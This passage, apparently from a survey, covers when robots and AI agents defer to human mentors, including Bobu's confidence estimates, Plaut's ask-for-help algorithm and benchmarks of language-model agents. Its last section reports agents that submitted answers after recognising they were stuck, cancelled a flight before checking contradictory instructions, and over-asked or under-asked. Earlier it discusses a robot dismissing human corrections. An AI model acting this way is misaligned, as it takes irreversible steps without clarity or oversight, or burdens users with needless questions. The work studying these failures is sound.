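| Middle path, whichever she wants | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

A low path is evidence for high confidence, and a middle path for β = 0. If the robot starts with equal belief in the three values of β, one middle path raises its belief in β = 0 to 53%, and five raise it to 82%.

The robot learns less from human input when its confidence, β, is low. At β = 0, every objective gives the input the same probability, so the input does not change the robot's beliefs about θ. The robot can also raise an alarm when the most probable β is below a threshold under every objective. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working jointly with a person should then stop and ask for clarification, while a robot doing its own task near a person might dismiss the correction and carry on.

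Dismissing a correction conflicts with Milli and colleagues' recommendation that a robot obey a human whose orders it can't explain. A robot's inability to explain a correction is a good reason not to generalize from it, but poor evidence that the correction is wrong, especially if the robot may lack a feature. The robot can avoid the conflict by carrying out the correction without updating its objective.

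A low β means a high estimate of the noise in the person's behaviour, so situational confidence relies on the same effect that made the straight line's noise estimate too high. It works as an alarm only if the designer knows roughly how noisy people's behaviour is when one of the robot's hypotheses fits them.

### Demonstrations by twelve people

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm with seven joints as it moved a cup from a shelf to just above a table, passing a laptop. The robot's model had three features: the efficiency of the motion, the distance to the table and the distance to the laptop. The model allowed 19 weightings of these features and nine levels of confidence between 0.01 and 100. The researchers told the participants what to aim for, and so knew whether the model included the relevant feature.

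| Aim | Did the robot have the feature? | Single demonstrations | All 12 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | yes | right objective with high confidence in 10 of 12 | right objective, lower confidence |
| Avoid the person's body | no | low confidence in every objective | low confidence in every objective |
| Avoid the body, from another starting point | no | some: high confidence in avoiding the laptop; others: low confidence | low confidence, slightly higher for avoiding the laptop |
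| Stay close to the table | yes | no clear favourite | right objective, fairly high confidence |

The first two rows show the method working as intended. Even so, in the first row, two demonstrations that came too close to the laptop lowered the most probable β for the whole group to about 1, compared with 100 for a good single demonstration. A few clumsy demonstrations can therefore lower confidence a lot, though here it stayed well above the level for the missing feature.

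In the third row, the robot failed to detect a missing feature in some of the demonstrations. From the new starting point, several people moved the cup away from their bodies along a route that also avoided the laptop, and the robot concluded with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. Other people ignored the laptop and took a short route, and those demonstrations revealed that a feature was missing.

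The last row shows the opposite error. By the robot's measure, the best way to stay close to the table is to lower the cup immediately and then move it just above the surface. People lowered it gradually, which seemed more natural, so the robot could not clearly identify the objective from one demonstration, even though it had the right feature. Twelve demonstrations were enough, but the researchers had given everyone the same aim. If the 12 people had wanted different things, the robot could have lost confidence for that reason alone when it pooled their demonstrations.

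### Corrections during a task

When a person pushes a robot during a task, the robot has too little time to update a belief over every pair of θ and β. Bobu and colleagues therefore estimate confidence from the efficiency of the push:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

Here u is the person's push, u* is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the weight given to effort. Suppose height is the only known feature. If a person pushes 1 unit down and 0.3 units sideways, the squared effort exceeds the minimum by 0.09. If she pushes 1 unit down and 3 units sideways, it exceeds the minimum by 9, so the estimated confidence is 100 times lower than for the first push. The large sideways push suggests she wanted to change something other than height.

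The robot then updates its weights by

θ_new = θ_old − αp(Φ_pushed − Φ_planned),

where α is a step size and the bracket is the change in features that the push caused. The factor p lies between 0 and 1, and it is close to 0 when the known features probably do not explain the push. Ordinary methods set p to 1 and learn from every push in full.

To relate β̂ to this probability, Bobu and colleagues recorded single corrections from 12 other people. Confidence was significantly higher when the robot knew the feature the person was correcting (p = 0.0017). Corrections to unknown features also noticeably changed the known ones, so a robot that learned from every push would have drawn false conclusions.

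Another 12 people took part in the main study. The robot carried a cup too high above the table or at the wrong angle, and in half of the tasks its model lacked the feature that needed correcting. Each participant saw the desired motion and corrected the robot under two learning methods, one that estimated confidence and one that kept it fixed. The researchers measured how far the features of the resulting motion were from the desired ones and how much the weights moved during learning.

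| Measure | Robot had the feature | Robot lacked the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the desired motion | no significant difference (p = 0.9991) | smaller with estimated confidence (p = 0.001) |
| Wandering of the weights | no significant difference (p = 0.16) | less with estimated confidence (p = 0.0025) |

Participants also reported less unintended learning when the robot estimated its confidence (p = 0.0046), but their ratings of how well it completed the task and understood their wishes did not differ significantly. Bobu and colleagues conclude that estimating confidence does no harm when the robot has the right feature. The averages support this for the robot's motion, although a study of 12 people could easily miss a modest slowdown in learning.

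The robot avoided learning something false, but it still did not learn the missing feature. The calibration data also included corrections to the cup's height and angle, the same two features as in the main study, so the results do not show how well the method would recognize corrections to a feature nobody had anticipated.

### Different faults, identical confidence

A low β shows that the robot explains the person's behaviour poorly, but not why. In the cup example, three people might each choose a path ten times.

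| Choices | Likely cause | Total height |
|---|---|---|
| 3 low, 4 middle and 3 high, in no particular order | carelessness | 10 |
| 5 low, then 5 high | a change of mind | 10 |
| 10 middle | a missing feature, such as the laptop | 10 |

All three people leave the robot with the same belief about θ and β, because under the model the probability of a series of choices depends only on the total of their features, which is 10 in each case. If the robot initially considered β = 0, 1 and 3 equally likely, it now gives β = 0 a probability of about 96% for each person. Yet the second person's choices fit one of the robot's objectives perfectly until her wishes changed, and another perfectly afterwards.

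The robot can separate these cases using information that the total leaves out. For the person who changed her mind, it will find high confidence in both the first and second halves if it analyses them separately, but with opposite objectives. A conformal test martingale that used the height of each path as its score could also detect the change, given enough choices. To separate carelessness from a missing feature, the robot can offer the same choice repeatedly. A careless person's choices will vary, while someone who cares about a feature the robot lacks will keep choosing the middle path.

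Bobu and colleagues leave people who change their minds to future work. They also acknowledge that their method cannot tell a missing objective from a wrong model of how people act. For example, someone who always lowers a cup gradually doesn't make the random errors that the model assumes people make, though she is neither careless nor guided by an unknown feature.

A richer class of objectives can make a missing feature harder to detect. Suppose the robot can also put a weight on the square of the height. The cost function h² − 2h is lowest at a height of 1, so ten middle paths now fit almost perfectly, and the robot becomes confident that the person likes middle heights. This works while the laptop stays where it is, but if someone moves it so that only the low path is clear of the laptop, the robot will still choose the middle one.

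Bobu and colleagues regard this as perhaps the biggest limitation of their approach. An expressive class will usually contain an objective that explains any single input, so only many varied inputs can show that no objective explains them all. This complicates the advice from Milli and colleagues to give a robot too many features rather than too few. Extra features make the robot more obedient, but they can also make it harder to detect that others are missing.

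### Asking about neglected features

Once a robot finds that its objectives fit badly, it could ask the person which features matter. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, developed a way to choose the question, based on the observation that people rarely attend to every feature when they demonstrate a task. A feature the person attends to, such as the angle of a cup she is keeping upright, will vary little between demonstrations, while one she ignores, such as the distance to a laptop, will vary widely.

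Their robot compares each feature's variance in the person's demonstrations with its variance when simulated demonstrators attend to that feature and when they ignore it. It then names the features the person probably neglected, for example by telling her that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations. It has to ask because high-variance demonstrations are equally probable whether she doesn't care about the laptop or cares but didn't attend to it.

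Merker and colleagues tested the questions with 12 people and a real robot arm. New demonstrations improved the learned objective's performance by 0.021 on a normalized scale when the robot had named the feature. They worsened it by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance, and by 0.016 when it only showed its current behaviour. Even after the robot named the feature, demonstrations worsened performance by 0.017 if the learning algorithm wasn't told which feature each one was about. The robot always named the right feature in this study, so the results show the value of a correct question but don't show whether the robot can find one.

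Demonstrations take physical effort, so a second paper, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), has the robot show two motions and ask which one the person prefers. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it inferred about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. The robot is then most uncertain about the neglected features, so a standard rule for choosing informative questions selects pairs of motions that differ in them.

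In simulations, this method scored 13% higher than the standard one after five questions and 11% higher after ten. When the diagnosis was wrong, it started at a disadvantage because the robot had discarded correct information about a well-taught feature. In a study with 12 people, the targeted questions improved the learned objective, and so did an explanation of what to look for, but Merker and colleagues again supplied the correct diagnosis.

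Both methods start from a list of candidate features, so they can find features that people taught badly but not features missing from the list. Designers can lengthen the list, and the first paper notes that language models can now propose task-relevant features from a description of the task. But if distance to the person's body is not on the list, the calculation leaves out its variance and the robot never asks about it.

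### Teaching the robot a new feature

To add a feature that is not on any list, the robot needs a different kind of input. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) builds on an earlier method, Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL). In FERL, a person moves the robot from a place where the unknown feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from directly above a laptop to well away from it. A neural network then learns a function that decreases along each of these paths, and the robot adds that function to its features.

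Such traces can be ambiguous in the same way as the demonstrations that avoided both the body and the laptop. Moving the arm away from a laptop also moves it away from a cup beside the laptop. Ngui and colleagues therefore let the person keep the robot's motion fixed and move the objects. If she moves only the laptop, the change can't be due to the cup.

Ngui and colleagues tested this with a laptop that the robot should avoid and a cup beside it that didn't matter. When they moved the robot, none of the four network designs learned that only the laptop mattered. When they moved the laptop, one design learned roughly the right feature, two assigned a cost to too wide an area, and FERL's original design did not associate the cost with the laptop. The successful design took each object's position relative to the robot's hand as an input, so it already had the information needed to represent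 the new feature. The researchers generated all the traces themselves and have not yet studied whether other people would choose to move the right object.

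## Matching deference to the fault

The self-checks differ in which faults they can reveal, so an agent needs several to decide what kind of help to ask for. The table shows how each signal responds when a fault occurs alone. Cells beginning with "only" mark signals that need a second fault or a second test.

| Signal | Novel inputs | Label shift | Concept shift | Wrong hypothesis class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
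| Novelty detector | detects | misses | misses | misses |
| Two-sample test on inputs | detects | detects | misses | misses |
| Disagreement among the agent's hypotheses | often detects, but less as data grow | misses | misses | misses |
| Errors against earlier errors | only if predictions fail there | usually detects | detects | only if the inputs also move |
| Errors against the model's claims | only if predictions fail there | detects | detects | detects |
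| Recall and specificity over time | only if predictions fail there | only with a count of outcomes | detects | misses |
| Old data reweighted and refitted | misses | misses | only with a fit to new data | detects |

Most signals respond to more than one fault, so the agent has to combine them. For example, excess error on held-out training data suggests a wrong hypothesis class if the fit also changes when the data are reweighted. Excess error on recent data suggests label shift if outcome frequencies have changed but recall and specificity have not.

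### The response to each fault

If the inputs are novel, the mentor has to know the new conditions. To find out when it can stop asking about these inputs, the agent can record its prediction before seeing each of the mentor's answers. If n such predictions in a row are correct, the error rate on inputs of that kind is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. 60 correct predictions put the error rate below about 5%, and 300 put it below about 1%. In the running example, a learner that has found y = x² would pass this test on inputs between 1 and 2. A learner limited to straight lines would keep failing, which is a reason to look for another fault.

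If the frequencies of the outcomes have changed, someone who can establish outcomes, such as a laboratory, should test a random sample of recent cases. Meanwhile, the agent needs to defer only where the new frequencies could change its decision. Suppose it treats patients whose probability of disease exceeds 50%, its scores are calibrated for a base rate of 10%, and the new base rate could be anything from 10% to 50%. Patients with scores below 10% stay under the treatment threshold whatever the new base rate, and those with scores above 50% stay over it, so the agent needs to defer to the mentor only on patients in between. If 25 of 50 tested patients turn out to be sick, the base rate is probably between 36% and 64%, and the range of doubtful scores narrows to about 6% to 17%. The agent can stop deferring once few patients fall in that range.

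If the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, the agent should defer on every input the change may affect, however familiar. The mentor has to know the new relation, since one who learned the old one may repeat the agent's mistakes. The agent can resume when a model fitted to recent outcomes predicts other recent outcomes as accurately as its error estimates imply. This may not take many outcomes. If y = x² has become y = x² + 0.5, and the agent knows that only the intercept moved, it can estimate the change from 25 new outcomes with a standard error of 0.02. An agent that doesn't know what changed will need more.

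If the hypothesis class is wrong, the mentor has to decide the cases where the misfit matters until a designer enlarges the class. More data of the same kind cannot end the deference, because the best line would still miss the curve by 1/6 at x = 0.

The mentor's answers can make the misfit worse elsewhere. Suppose the agent asks about inputs below 0.1, where its line predicts too low, and adds the answers to its training data until they make up half of it. The refitted line is roughly y = 0.85x − 0.07. Its error at x = 0 falls from 0.167 to 0.066, so the fault would seem to be gone if the agent tested only the inputs it asked about. But the error at x = 1 rises to 0.215, and over the whole range, the share of predictions that miss the curve by more than 0.1 rises from 14% to 36%.

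The agent should keep deferring until a model from a larger class passes two tests. The model's error on held-out data should not exceed its predicted error in any group of inputs, and reweighting the data should not change its fit.

### Asking unless the mentor has given the same answer nearby

In 2024, Plaut and colleagues proposed an algorithm that acts alone only if the mentor has already taken the same action at a similar input. The more general version that Plaut and colleagues published in 2025 works as follows for an agent that will make T decisions:

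1. A learner assigns a weight to each policy in a known class, or in a finite approximation of it, and uses the weights to propose an action.
2. The agent searches its stored questions for inputs at which the mentor took the proposed action, and measures the distance to the nearest one.
3. If that distance exceeds a threshold ε, the agent asks, takes the mentor's action, and stores the input with the answer.
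4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.
5. In any round, with probability k/T, it also observes the mentor's action for learning purposes and lowers the weights of the policies that disagree.

The guarantees rest on these assumptions:

- The mentor follows one fixed policy, and that policy belongs to the class the agent knows.
- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension or a finite VC dimension, two measures of how many arbitrary patterns of actions a class can reproduce. With a finite Littlestone dimension, an adversary may choose the inputs. With only a finite VC dimension, no set of inputs may be more than 1/σ times as likely as under a fixed reference distribution.
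- Local generalization holds, meaning that an action the mentor would take at x′ loses at most L·‖x − x′‖ in payoff at x.
- The agent can measure distances between inputs exactly.

The agent doesn't need to know L or observe its payoffs, and the mentor doesn't have to be optimal. The main theorems cover two actions, and a standard construction extends them to more than two.

Let n be the number of dimensions of the input, d the dimension of the policy class, and D the greatest distance between any two inputs that occur. Plaut and colleagues set ε = T^(−1/(n+1)) and k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The agent's total shortfall against the mentor, summed over all T chances of avoiding an irreparable mistake, is then at most of the order

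L · T^(−1/(2n+2)) · (d log T + 1/σ),

and the expected number of questions is at most of the order

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d + 1/σ + E[Dⁿ]).

If an adversary chooses the inputs, the terms in 1/σ drop out. As T grows, the shortfall tends to zero. So does the share of decisions that require a question, if the inputs stay within a bounded range. When the agent must also earn reward, its average reward approaches the mentor's. The 2024 version has exponents of −1/(2n+1) for the shortfall and (4n+1)/(4n+2) for the questions, so its bounds allow more questions but slightly less risk.

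The question rate does fall, but it can fall extremely slowly. The designer fixes k/T in advance, so the random questions in step 5 are equally frequent throughout a run and are rarer only for agents with longer runs. With one input dimension and 10,000 decisions, ε is 0.01 and the agent asks a random question in 10% of rounds. With ten dimensions, it does so in 66% of rounds, and reducing that to 10% would take 10²² decisions. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest that an initial set of examples could reduce it.

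### When the mentor's policy is outside the class

The proof bounds the shortfall by the number of wrong proposals times the largest loss from any one of them. The bound on that loss doesn't depend on realizability. When the agent acts alone, the mentor has already taken the same action in a situation within ε of the current one, so by local generalization the action loses at most Lε.

The bound on the number of wrong proposals depends on realizability. A learning guarantee limits how many more errors a learner makes than the best policy in its class. If the mentor's policy is in the class, the best policy makes no errors, so the guarantee limits the learner's total errors. If the best policy disagrees with the mentor on a share δ of inputs, the number of wrong proposals can grow like δT. Multiplying this by Lε gives δL·T^(n/(n+1)), which grows with T instead of shrinking.

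The bound on questions fails for the same reason. It counts questions asked when the proposal was right separately from those asked when it was wrong. Stored answers eventually cover the input space, which limits the first count, but only the number of wrong proposals limits the second.

Plaut and colleagues explicitly assume realizability, so their theorems don't cover a mentor whose policy is outside the policy class. They note that ordinary learning bounds, which don't need this assumption, are too weak for their result about reward. They also list knowledge of the policy class among the assumptions that future work could relax.

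Suppose, for example, that inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the mentor takes action A between 1/4 and 3/4 and action B elsewhere. The agent's class contains only policies that take B below some threshold and A above it. The best threshold is 1/4, so the agent learns to propose A for every input above 3/4, where the mentor takes B.

With 10,000 decisions and ε = 0.01, the agent acts wrongly only in a narrow strip just above 3/4, where a stored input at which the mentor took A is close enough. From 0.76 to 1, no such input is close enough, so the agent asks every time. It therefore asks on roughly a quarter of its inputs, however long it runs. It makes at most about √T mistakes in the strip, and each adds at most L/√T to the risk, so the total added risk is at most about L but need not tend to zero.

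In this example, the algorithm mostly responds to a wrong class as it should. It keeps deferring however many answers it receives, because it searches only for inputs at which the mentor took the proposed action. If it treated an input as familiar whenever any earlier question was close, as an ordinary novelty detector would, its stored questions would soon make the top quarter look familiar, and it would act wrongly there. It could avoid most of the questions by copying the nearest stored answer, but that would amount to using a larger class.

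If the correct action for an input changes, the bound on loss may instead fail, because an answer stored before the change can lead the agent to take the wrong action when it sees that input again.

### Counting failures and needless questions

How much it helps to ask a mentor about novel inputs depends on where the agent's mistakes occur. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions and has a mentor who is never wrong. The agent would mispredict 50 of the 500 novel inputs. It would also mispredict 380 of the 9,500 familiar inputs because no hypothesis in its class fits them. All 380 lie in a region that contains 600 familiar inputs.

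| Agent defers on | Failures caught | Failures missed | Needless questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 430 | 0 |
| Novel inputs | 50 | 380 | 450 |
| Novel inputs and the region | 430 | 0 | 670 |
| Everything | 430 | 0 | 9,570 |

Deferring on novel inputs catches only 12% of the failures, even though the novelty detector in this example is perfect. Deferring on the region as well catches all of them but adds 220 needless questions.

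The best choice also depends on how much worse a missed failure is than a needless question. Asking about novel inputs alone is better than never asking only if a missed failure is more than 9 times as bad as a needless question. If it is more than 24 times as bad, asking about everything is better than asking about novel inputs alone. Asking about novel inputs and the region is always better than asking about everything, as long as the region is right and the mentor never errs.

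### Auditing familiar decisions

The agent can defer on the region only if someone finds it, and asking about novel inputs will not reveal it. In a random audit, the agent picks some familiar inputs at random and asks about them regardless of how sure it is.

An audit of 2% of the familiar inputs yields 190 labels and should reveal about 8 errors. The chance of finding none is less than 1 in 2,000. Eight errors would imply an error rate between roughly 2% and 8%, which is imprecise but enough to show that familiar inputs are not safe.

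Locating the errors is harder. If the designer grouped the inputs beforehand and one group happens to match the region, about 12 of the labels will fall in it. About 8 of those 12 will be errors, compared with none of the other 178, so the region will stand out. Otherwise, the agent has to draw a boundary from the errors it found. If there is only one input variable and the region is an interval with errors spread evenly across it, the smallest interval containing all 8 errors covers 7/9 of the region on average, so the agent would miss about 84 of the 380 failures. With five independent input variables, a box drawn the same way would cover only about 28% of the region. The agent should therefore ask more questions near the known errors before fixing the boundary.

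The audit doesn't rule out failures on the remaining familiar inputs either. Even if all 178 labels outside a group chosen beforehand are correct, the error rate there could be as high as 1.7%, or about 150 failures among 8,900 inputs, so it makes sense to keep auditing them. Continuing at 2% adds 178 needless questions, for a total of 848, which is less than a tenth of the number needed to ask about every input. The random questions in the algorithm of Plaut and colleagues also serve as an audit, although the algorithm uses them to adjust its weights rather than to test the hypothesis class.

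The ranking can change if the region is wrong or the mentor makes mistakes. The next table shows how many failures remain in each case. In the second column, the chosen 600 inputs contain only 190 of the 380 structural failures. In the last two columns, the region is right but the mentor errs at random.

| Agent defers on | Region right, perfect mentor | Region misses half | Mentor wrong 1% of the time | Mentor wrong 4% of the time |
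|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 430 | 430 | 430 | 430 |
| Novel inputs | 380 | 380 | 385 | 400 |
| Novel inputs and the region | 0 | 190 | 11 | 44 |
| Everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 400 |

With the misdrawn region, the agent asks 860 needless questions and misses 190 failures. Asking about everything is better than deferring on that region if a missed failure is more than about 46 times as bad as a needless question, which an irreparable failure easily is. Deferring on the misdrawn region is still better than deferring on novel inputs alone if a missed failure is more than about twice as bad as a needless question.

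A fallible mentor reverses the comparison, because an agent that asks about everything replaces some of its correct decisions with the mentor's errors. At a 4% error rate, the mentor introduces 356 failures among the 8,900 familiar inputs that the agent would have handled correctly. Deferring on everything then leaves as many failures as deferring only on novel inputs. To minimize failures, the agent should ask only where its own error rate exceeds the mentor's. In this example, the agent's error rate is 10% on novel inputs, 63% in the region and zero elsewhere.

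Mentor errors also contaminate the audit. With yes-or-no decisions and a mentor who is wrong 4% of the time, 190 audited decisions would produce about 15 disagreements, and the mentor would be wrong in half of them. Someone has to check the disagreements against actual outcomes before using them to draw a region.

### Language-model agents that ask for help

Recent experiments test whether language-model agents ask for help at the right times, but mostly in situations other than the four faults. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) contains 300 software and database tasks that each lack several pieces of necessary information. A value may be missing, a request may have several meanings, or two instructions may conflict. The agent can question a simulated human, which supplies the information only if the question targets one of these gaps.

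An agent cannot learn from practice on similar tasks what a particular user meant by, say, a "quick" pit stop. It needs a missing input rather than a better model, and one good answer can be enough for it to stop deferring. The closest parallel among the earlier examples is a variable that nobody recorded.

With full information, the four models that Trinh and colleagues tested solved 86–91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to ask for what was missing, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 39%. On software tasks, the best result with questions was 9%. (The paper's text gives 38% and 12% for these two results.)

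The models failed in different ways. On database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the gaps, which corresponds to missed failure. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 59%, but only 36% of its questions were relevant, which is closer to over-deference. Many gaps became visible only during the work. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the task description but not explore the database, the share of gaps it found fell from 61% to 11%, so a check before the task starts would miss most of the gaps.

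Trinh and colleagues score an agent's questions by the harmonic mean of the share of gaps it resolves and the share of its questions that are relevant. This penalizes agents that ask about everything, but it is a poor guide when errors are irreversible. In the illustrative count of 10,000 decisions, the corresponding score would be 11% for deferring on novel inputs, which misses 380 failures, and 8% for deferring on everything. Deferring on novel inputs and the region would score 56%.

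The same concern applies to training. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward equal to the share of gaps found. In a task with four gaps, the expected reward for a question is positive if it has more than about a 15% chance of resolving a new gap. A designer worried about irreparable mistakes would want a lower threshold.

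The training improved both the questions and the share of tasks solved, and an agent trained on database tasks also improved on software tasks. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty it cannot resolve. The transfer partly supports this, but both kinds of task used the same question tool and the same three types of gap, and each test set had only 30 tasks. The result doesn't show that the model would notice a changed relation or a wrong hypothesis class.

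In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of deference error together. They created 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, which makes it right to act in one version and wrong in the other. An agent passes a pair only if it acts in the first version and refuses or asks for clarification in the second, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs. On average, the models were right 81% of the time when they should act and 59% when they should not.

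Liu and colleagues use eight kinds of trigger. Some are incomplete or contradictory instructions, as in HiL-Bench. Others are failed tools and conflicting records, which resemble faults in a data pipeline. High-stakes actions make an error more serious without making it more likely. Conflicting records were the hardest trigger, with 28% of pairs passed on average, and missing tools were the easiest, with 67%. None of the categories isolates label shift, concept shift or a wrong hypothesis class.

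Many failures in these experiments might have happened even with a better detector. When the trigger appeared only during the task, 74% of the agents' failures to stop came after a tool had returned the relevant information. Similarly, Trinh and colleagues found that in 45% of the Claude Opus 4.6 failures they classed as alignment failures, the model recognized in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. Such an agent needs a rule that makes it ask a question when it recognizes a problem.

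The agent also has to ask the question before taking any irreversible step. In one task by Liu and colleagues, seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory. Overall, the agents were no more cautious when their actions would change something, although mistakes usually do more harm in such tasks. They correctly held back in 58.5% of them, compared with 61.8% of information-only tasks.

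Both sets of scores come from simulated tasks, and Liu and colleagues ran each task only once per model. The models were available in the first half of 2026, so the scores may already be out of date. Liu and colleagues point to a possible remedy in a concurrent proposal by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, in which a checkpoint blocks an action if the agent lacks a clear specification, adequate verification or the authority to proceed. The agent then asks for clarification, runs a limited check or hands over the task.
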